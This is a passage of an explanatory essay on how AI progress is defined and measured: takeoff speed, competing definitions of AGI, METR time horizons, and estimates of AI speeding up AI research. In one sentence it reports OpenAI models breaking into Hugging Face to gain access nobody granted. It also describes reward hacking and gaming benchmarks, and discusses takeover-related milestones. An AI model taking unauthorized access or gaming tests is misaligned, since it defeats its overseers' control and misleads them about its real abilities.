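AI would cause both, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the price to a political faction. Rival governments could keep their best systems off the market. Building factories and finding customers for new products can also take longer than a conquest. Cortés took Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated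 the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this analogy.

He proposed to call a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- There are smaller AI failures that people can learn from.
- The most important AI systems differ from one another.
- Many people are alarmed about the risk.
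- Progress is spread across many projects.
- The world has already become strange, with many important things happening quickly.

Kokotajlo accepted that this definition lacks precise resolution criteria, but he thought it was better to sharpen a definition of the right thing than to settle for an easy definition of the wrong thing. In Carnap's terms, he gave up some exactness for similarity. As a result, two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow, for instance if three of the conditions held and two did not.

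The same scenario can also be a fast takeoff by Kokotajlo's definition and a slow one by Christiano's. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. Later, as costs fall, output doubles in four years and then in one.

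In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo wrote that he had discussed it with Christiano but had not persuaded him. Christiano thought that companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product, so the AI products could speed up the economy before much better AI arrived. If Christiano is right, the choice between the definitions matters less, because growth would accelerate before the point of no return. People can already gather evidence on this by measuring how long new AI systems take to come into wide use.

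A short post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, later raised the problem of regulation. If governments keep AI out of housing and medicine, AI could become very capable while GDP hardly changes. Some people who expected this refused to count ChatGPT as evidence for a slow takeoff. The post also misstates Christiano's definition as something like several months of very high GDP growth, which shows that even a definition with numbers can change as people repeat it from memory.

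GDP could lag behind AI even if regulators do nothing to slow growth. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. An economy growing by 5% a year takes 14 years to double. If their forecast holds for the whole world, Christiano's test will remain unresolved for a long time, however capable AI becomes.

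### Slow, but perhaps sooner

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon objected to the word "slow". Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time, but in the sense Christiano popularized, it could well take less. If people use AI to improve AI throughout, each advance helps produce the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI tends to contribute little to its own development until near the end. Raemon expected policymakers to hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time.

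The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes the same point on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, using the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. He draws the slow takeoff above the fast one at every date, as in the table above. Yudkowsky had already objected that curves drawn this way reach superintelligence at about the same time, whereas people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later. Christiano's test does not settle the timing, because it fixes only the order of the doublings. The slow path in the table would still count as slow if it were shifted twenty years later.

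Raemon wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and would also have accepted "soft" and "hard". "Continuous" and "discontinuous" were fine in principle, but Raemon doubted that people would stick to words with so many syllables. One reader agreed that the old terms were confusing but had never understood them as Raemon did. To this reader, a "fast" takeoff meant a steep curve, which fits the table, where the fast takeoff has the steepest single year. The reader suggested describing the start as soon or late and the takeoff itself as rapid or gradual, because "slow" could refer to either.

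"Smooth" is clearer than "slow", but a smooth takeoff can still fail Christiano's test for a slow one. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes hypothetical AI that can replace people at everything, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output grows along a smooth exponential. If it triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces as much as people do. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to that level, which together with ordinary growth in human output more than doubles the total, so the takeoff is only just slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people do. With human output flat, the total has grown by only about half in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

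People also used the word "takeoff" without Christiano's numbers. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that Altman usually says just "slow takeoff", and can say only that he probably means a slow, continuous one. A newcomer who takes "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is far away would find the title contradictory.

### Named milestones

Some forecasters have since replaced the adjectives with a length of time between two specified points. Tom Davidson, whose model Alexander was describing, estimated about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. "Could" means that the AI is clever enough, whether or not any company has put it to work. The measure therefore includes progress even when regulation keeps AI out of use, but statisticians cannot calculate it from employment figures.

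The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads and which published the scenario *AI 2027*, measures takeoff from the arrival of the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders have to infer what it would choose from signs such as how much AI speeds up the engineers' work.

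AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff up to superintelligence. It defines an AI as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. This is more exact than "far beyond human level", but it depends on the scale used to measure the lead. Suppose the best chess player is 400 Elo points above the median professional, which corresponds to ten times the odds of winning. A superintelligent player would have to be 800 points above the best human if the lead is measured in Elo, but only about 180 points if it is measured in odds.

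Eli Lifland, who works on the model, gave a 30% chance of going from one milestone to the other in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), he gave a median of two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten. He also warned listeners not to subtract one of his median dates from another. His medians for the Automated Coder and for AI that matches top experts at almost everything are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years. This can happen if, for example, there are three equally likely futures in which the first milestone comes in 2028, 2032 or 2034 and the second follows one, eight or one years later, respectively. The median dates are then 2032 and 2035, but the median wait is one year.

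Forethought, where Davidson now works, concentrates on a narrower process, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden mainly consider how quickly AI systems have come to need less computing for the same performance when judging whether this will happen. The AI Futures Project instead considers how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, and also allows for growth in computing power. Forecasts of a "one-year takeoff" from these two groups could therefore describe different processes, but readers can find out where they differ.

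By November 2026 forecasters had many milestones to choose from. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events people may mean when they talk about how much time is left, including AI taking over AI research, the point of no return, and everyone's death.

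Christiano now thinks that a very rapid takeoff could be close. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so it would have to grow by more than 80% in that year to complete a four-year doubling. If it grew by less, and the superintelligence then doubled output in a single year, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 definition.

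## Should "AGI" be defined or abandoned?

Many forecasters measure takeoff from the arrival of AGI, but they don't agree on what it is. Researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s for the general-purpose machines they hoped to build, unlike the "narrow" programs of the time, which each did one thing, such as filtering spam. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Both were talking about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

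### One system, three verdicts

Astra's abilities are uneven. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test for AI agents. Whether it is AGI depends on the definition:

| Source of the definition | What AGI must do | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | Handle an open-ended range of tasks, including ones it was not directly trained to do | Yes, and so were the language models of 2023 |
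| François Chollet | "Efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data" | Arguably |
| OpenAI's charter | "Outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with a high degree of autonomy | Probably not |

Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

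The best evidence on Chollet's definition comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI agents in unfamiliar environments without telling them the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to save, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI. The AI researcher Joscha Bach would also object to the word "efficiently", because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. ARC-AGI-3 measures only how efficiently a model learns after that training.

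OpenAI's definition is the hardest to apply, since no benchmark covers most of the work in an economy. Even people who accept it can disagree about whether a particular model meets it. The commentator Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 did. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to settle the term's meaning. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it takes ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and makes each worth 10% of the total score. For example, a model can earn one of the points for general knowledge by getting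 top marks in two American school-level physics exams.

GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The score leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that could not retain anything new but was perfect at everything else would score 90%, and Reynolds doubts that it would be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the simple average and proposes a score based on how coherent the abilities are. The choice of average can change the result greatly. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores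 is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that only a score of 100% counts as AGI, and at 100% every average gives the same result. The weights affect only how close a system seems to AGI, but many readers will want the score to judge that. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, so a reader who assumed the same rate of progress would expect AGI in early 2029. This assumes that the remaining 43 points will be as easy to gain, although ten of them require a kind of memory on which neither model scored any points.

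### Questions that have to resolve

Forecasting sites need definitions that can eventually settle a question. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play, and pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. A companion question about the first "general" AI system has harder tests, including a complex manual task.

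The question's Turing test has caused problems. It was based on an existing competition, the Loebner Prize, and the site's administrators had to read old transcripts to decide how hard the judges' questions should be. A judge could also ask for something that the AI's developer forbids, and a refusal would reveal the AI even if it could otherwise imitate a person perfectly. The test also requires someone to organise it.

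Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the weaker system moved only six weeks earlier, from 17 October to 3 September 2027. The median for the general system moved about two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030. It would be odd for the more distant date to move so much further if both questions measured progress towards AGI. Forecasters may be considering the obstacles in the first question's rules, and they may be answering the second from a general impression of AGI. In either case, anyone who quotes these dates as forecasts of "AGI" should state the criteria.

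The general question can resolve even if nobody demonstrates a system that passes all the tests. A system's developers can credibly state that it would pass, or a committee of the question's author and two experts can decide by majority vote. This makes the question more likely to resolve, but the answer could depend on which experts the author chooses.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

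OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI because a lot of money depended on it. For years, their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

The wording in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is far more exact than the charter, but it has little to do with general intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. The test also leaves room for argument because it refers to the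 ability to generate profits, not to profits already made.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first.

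The arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. The companies had tried to determine when AGI arrived using a description, a sum of money and a panel, before settling on a fixed date for the payments instead. The payments therefore did not depend on whether Brockman was right when he said in September that AGI had arrived.

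### The case for giving up the word

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people should stop using "AGI", although she thinks it was once a good term. She compares it to a cloud because it covers many related ideas rather than one. A vague concept can be useful if it points listeners in roughly the right direction, as "justice" and "freedom" do. When every program was far from meeting any definition of AGI, the differences between the definitions hardly mattered. They might never have mattered if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, because it would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

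AI has developed unevenly, so today's systems, including Astra, meet some definitions of "AGI" and fall well short of others. One person may therefore use the term for a chatbot with web search, another for AI that could run civilisation by itself, and a third for a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain, while all three think they are discussing the same thing. Toner dates the problem to 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but not at human level in most ways.

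She argues that a vague term loses its value as people approach what it describes, so a word can be worth using for twenty years and then start to mislead.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there is an important threshold to name. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb. Nobody could miss the explosion, and it changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither property, because companies take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

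- Some definitions, such as OpenAI's, depend on AI's impact. But whether an AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, so no laboratory can test this by examining the AI alone.
- Others depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands cause and effect. Researchers cannot observe this directly, and machines can pass behavioural tests without it.
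- The most common kind depends on benchmark scores. Developers can train AI to do well on a benchmark without making it useful.

The argument about OpenAI's definition is convincing, and it explains why Ball and Cotra could not settle their dispute with a test score. The claim that no threshold matters is less secure, because it is a forecast about how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception, which is that some effects might be sudden if AI could speed up its own development without limit. They want early warning systems for this kind of self-improvement, and they add that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since either could occur without the other.

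They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to do. On this view, a very capable system need not be dangerous, because people can limit its access. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens this argument, because OpenAI's models used their capability to get access that nobody had given them.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, think the vagueness of "AGI" is useful to the people who use the term. They argue that companies define it to suit their finances, and that it suggests awesome power without committing anyone to a particular technology. They think it has helped to justify huge investments in data centres and a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in the United States.

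The contract supports part of this. OpenAI kept a loose definition in its public charter while privately agreeing on a dollar figure. But that does not show that the vagueness was deliberate, and a company can also profit from a precise definition by choosing one that its product meets. Hanna and Bender advise readers to ask, when they encounter a promise about AGI, which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up. Readers should also ask what the speaker means, because a self-interested forecast can still be right.

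### Is "superintelligence" still far enough away?

Toner suggests different replacements for the two main uses of "AGI". People often use the term to predict that everything will change after a certain point. She advises them to name the milestone that will cause the change and explain why, such as the full automation of AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, or AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses. Other people use "AGI" to say that AI still has a long way to go. She suggests they write "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence", which she roughly defines as AI that is far smarter than humans in most or all ways. She accepts that "superintelligence" is also vague, but thinks such AI is still far enough away for the term to be useful.

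That was easier to defend early in 2026 than it is now. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November when AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, and helped produce proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems. In mathematics, AI can now do things that the best mathematicians had failed to do for more than a century. VentureBeat adds that people still choose the research questions and work out what the answers mean.

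An AI that is far smarter than humans in all ways still seems well beyond a system with Astra's uneven scores. "Most ways" is harder to judge, because nobody has agreed on how to count them. The phrase "most or all" caused no problems while AI was far from both, but the difference between the two is now starting to matter, as the differences between definitions of AGI did before. Toner did say that she meant distance between concepts and did not know how long it would take to cover.

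People also use "AGI" and "superintelligence" inconsistently. Agüera y Arcas says that many now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the same complaint about recent tests of AGI. In September 2026, an executive order told American federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. Writers who need the term "AGI" can still use it, but should now say which abilities it covers.

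### AI that no longer needs people

Cotra tries to avoid "AGI" too, and in January 2026 she proposed a milestone that she thought would be harder to water down. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AI systems would need robots to maintain power stations and chip factories, and eventually to mine quartz, make new chips from it and put up buildings to house them.

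Cotra prefers this milestone partly because she is interested in whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so the milestone is connected to the danger. It depends on what people have built and put to use as well as on how clever the AI is, which Cotra considers an advantage. This also answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. She expects companies to automate the production of AI soon after they become able to, and thinks anyone who disagrees has a real disagreement with her about the future.

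Cotra also thinks the usual definitions are badly written. "Bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" sound exact, but they bore readers, and different people interpret them in very different ways. She instead describes the consequences that made the capability worth forecasting, such as a world where machines carry on without people, which is hard to confuse with a good chatbot.

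The definition did expose a large disagreement. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. They could also say why they differ. Lee thinks robots have hands that are too crude and break down too often, and he doubts AI would have the unwritten knowledge of the people who run chip factories. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough "brains", and that companies have strong reasons to train AI on the missing skills.

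Nobody can test for self-sufficiency by removing all the people. Cotra admits there will probably be a period when AI does most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, but people still help occasionally. It may be unclear then whether the system could manage without them. She suggests weaker milestones, such as the number of people needed to keep the AI population going. She finds it plausible that thousands could be enough at some point before full self-sufficiency, while Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. That number would be hard to estimate, but it would at least show whether AI was getting closer to self-sufficiency.

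### Ord and the last 1%

In March 2026 Toby Ord defended vague terms in an essay about planning for AI when nobody knows how soon it will arrive. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain and superintelligence to the sky above it. Hikers can't say exactly when they enter the cloud, but knowing about it helps them plan to bring ropes for the part with poor visibility and cameras for the view from above. Like Toner, Ord thinks such concepts become much less useful as we approach what they describe, but he doesn't conclude that people should abandon them.

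Ord's own forecasts are for the point at which AI can cause dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

A critic replied that Ord's example milestones differ widely and are all vague. People might argue for years about whether AI could take over, just as they have argued about whether AGI exists, and it is unclear how anyone would distinguish permanently unemployable people from those who are merely unemployed. The critic wanted "measurable and uncontroversial" milestones, and warned that Ord's would otherwise become less useful as people got close to them, which was the problem he had described.

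Ord agreed that his examples were vague and might not happen together, but he knew of no exact definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know how long people have to influence what happens, for instance by working out how to give AI the right goals or by pausing its development. His essay also cites the more measurable question of when AI will be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. A forecaster who answers it still has to work out how that date relates to the time people have left to influence what happens.

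The exact threshold also makes the forecast depend on the last 1% of jobs. Society might reserve some jobs for people because someone has to be legally responsible, or because clients want a personal relationship. If these made up 1.5% of remote jobs, AI could take over all the others without ever reaching the milestone. If they made up 0.5%, the same AI would reach it. Forecasters would have to study this difference closely, although it has almost nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous.

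A threshold of 90% would avoid most of that problem, but the forecaster would still have to connect remote jobs with the deadline. Ord's threshold does not fully avoid this step either. He joins his examples with "or", so mass unemployment would meet it even if AI were still many years away from being able to take over. Someone who wanted to know how much time was left to prevent a takeover would need a separate forecast of when AI would be able to take over, and the critic did not know how to make that measurable.

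## What goes wrong when a measurable substitute is used?

Every measurement comes with conditions, such as which tasks the researchers chose, how they scored them and how large the error could be. People who repeat the result often omit these conditions, and the number can then mislead as badly as the word it replaced. This has happened with METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of AI progress, and with several estimates of how much AI contributes to its own development.

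### How METR computes a time horizon

METR judges how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. Its method, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced with 170 tasks, has three steps:

- METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
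- AI agents attempt the same tasks, normally six times each.
- METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures, which gives a predicted chance of success for any length of task.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose that h is 16 hours and b is 1. The AI then has an 80% chance on a four-hour task, a 50% chance on a 16-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour task. An employer who needed it to succeed 98% of the time could give it only tasks of about 20 minutes.

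According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people who do them have no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The hours also don't measure how long an AI can work unattended, since it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

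### From half the time to a week's work

A 40-hour time horizon means roughly that the AI should succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 40 hours, but few people repeat all of those details.

The research group Epoch AI republishes the figures, and its *METR Time Horizons* explains that they are based on "the longest task that the model can complete". This description omits the 50% success rate and suggests a clean limit that doesn't exist. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks taking between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

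After METR updated its chart in November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The article refers to tasks, but its headline describes an amount of work. Most people's working week consists of many small jobs, conversations with colleagues and decisions that depend on what happened last month. METR does not treat hours as interchangeable, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

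Researchers also drop some of a measurement's conditions when they restate it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. A note in the paper shows that this comes from extending METR's trend, so a 50% chance of success on a task is restated as automation of a project. One of the method's main authors had called such speculation "fraught" in a list of limitations METR (2026) published in January. At the time, all of METR's tasks were self-contained, whereas most months-long projects require people to work together. Nobody had decided whether an AI with a three-year horizon would get feedback from a manager along the way.

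Long horizons are also hard to measure. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the collection, the results barely show where its success rate would fall to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), used new tasks that would take people far longer. A claim about a horizon of a working week therefore depends on these newer tasks.

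### Does it measure the right thing?

A measurement can be accurate and still miss what people wanted to know. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Loudness of voice has poor construct validity as a measure of anger, even when the loudness is recorded accurately. GDP has the same weakness as a measure of how dangerous AI has become.

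For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported scores of 98% to 100% on three difficult benchmarks for the previous version of one of these two. Epoch's results show that a reader can't infer from such scores that a model could do a particular job, though the scores themselves may be correct.

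METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two new tests that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Time horizons also vary greatly by subject. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by looking at its screen than on software tasks.

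*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a similar gap inside AI companies. It compares time horizons estimated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to forecast the automation of research. It is weaker evidence against METR, which had warned that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Naam also converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons rather than using METR's own measurements.

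Even on software tasks, equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

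A different definition of the horizon can produce much stranger numbers. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares an AI's success rate with people's instead of with a fixed 50%, which gives the horizon in its title, about 844,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes. Because the horizon depends so heavily on which people the AI is compared with, even an infinite horizon would not mean infinite intelligence. The forecast date for human-level performance changes much less, from early to late 2026.

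### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. If a hospital rewards short waiting times, for example, its staff may delay registering patients.

AI companies can easily train models for a test if a computer can check the answers, because they can reward the model whenever it succeeds at similar tasks. Until recently, all of METR's tasks could be checked this way. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of them fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon significantly. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was training its Codex models in those skills.

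Companies have commercial reasons to want the skills that METR's tasks test, and the post does not accuse them of trying to improve their position on METR's chart. Training probably does make their models better at such tasks. The horizon could then be correct for the tasks in the collection while becoming a worse guide to other work.

Models also sometimes exploit a flaw in a test to get credit for a task they have not done, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software and human reviewers to check for this before it publishes a result. These checks protect against false successes, but not against scores that reflect narrower skills learned from training on similar tasks.

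### Who is improving whom?

The same problems affect "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. Ord uses the term broadly, for AI that helps build better AI, which then helps more. By that definition, RSI is already happening at the leading AI companies. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI* uses an even broader definition that includes any improvement that compounds, even in human language and culture, so RSI has been going on for a very long time. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that "full RSI" may be less than a year away. A reader who knew only the abbreviation could think these writers disagree about the facts.

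Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its effect on the speed of progress, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". If progress doubled in speed, two years of advances would take one year, which does not qualify. At ten times the speed, they would take about ten weeks, which does. At four times, they would take six months, and it is unclear whether that is dramatic enough. The definition also sets no minimum duration for the faster pace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that making the term precise is "tricky" and remains to be done.

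Their condition for continued acceleration is more exact but easy to misread. Like Ord, they write that r must be greater than 1 once AI has automated all the research, but they define r as λ/β and he defines it as 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. With the earlier values of 0.8 and 0.5, however, Ord's r is 1.3 and theirs is 1.6, so a reader cannot compare estimates from the two papers without checking the definitions.

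Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If these values held and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. But for two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The estimates also measure research labour by counting people who publish in a field, another substitute with doubtful construct validity.

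### Four numbers from one company

In a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues describe the result as work that AI "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision". Readers could easily picture different things from these two descriptions, since someone can lead a project while other people do much of the work.

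Anthropic's own models provided the ratings behind this estimate. If they give AI too much credit, 26% is too high, but the increase could still be real if they rated both months the same way. Human raters are not necessarily better. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic survey about model use for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects.

Other figures from Anthropic measure other things:

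| Measure | Figure | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Writing code may not be what holds research back |
| Share of research and development that Claude led, August 2026 | 26% | It leaves out help with work that people led |
| How much more staff say they get done with internal models, autumn 2026 | About 12 times | Staff may overestimate the effect |
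| Speed of progress in AI capabilities, compared with before October 2025 | About twice as fast | More computing power could also contribute |

A journalist could use any of these figures to report how much AI is speeding up AI research, but they seem to conflict. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The larger figures are possible because AI also helps with work that people lead.

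The last two figures may also be compatible. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not multiplied in the same way. In her simple model, capabilities can improve twice as fast only if researchers get four to nine times as much done. She raises this to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner, and stresses that the number is very uncertain.

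Anthropic has also set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November that it might meet this threshold "imminently", and Cotra thinks it already has. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which, according to Mowshowitz, is consistent with progress at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. People can still disagree about whether Anthropic has met the definition, but better data could settle the disagreement.

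### Did Google DeepMind contradict itself?

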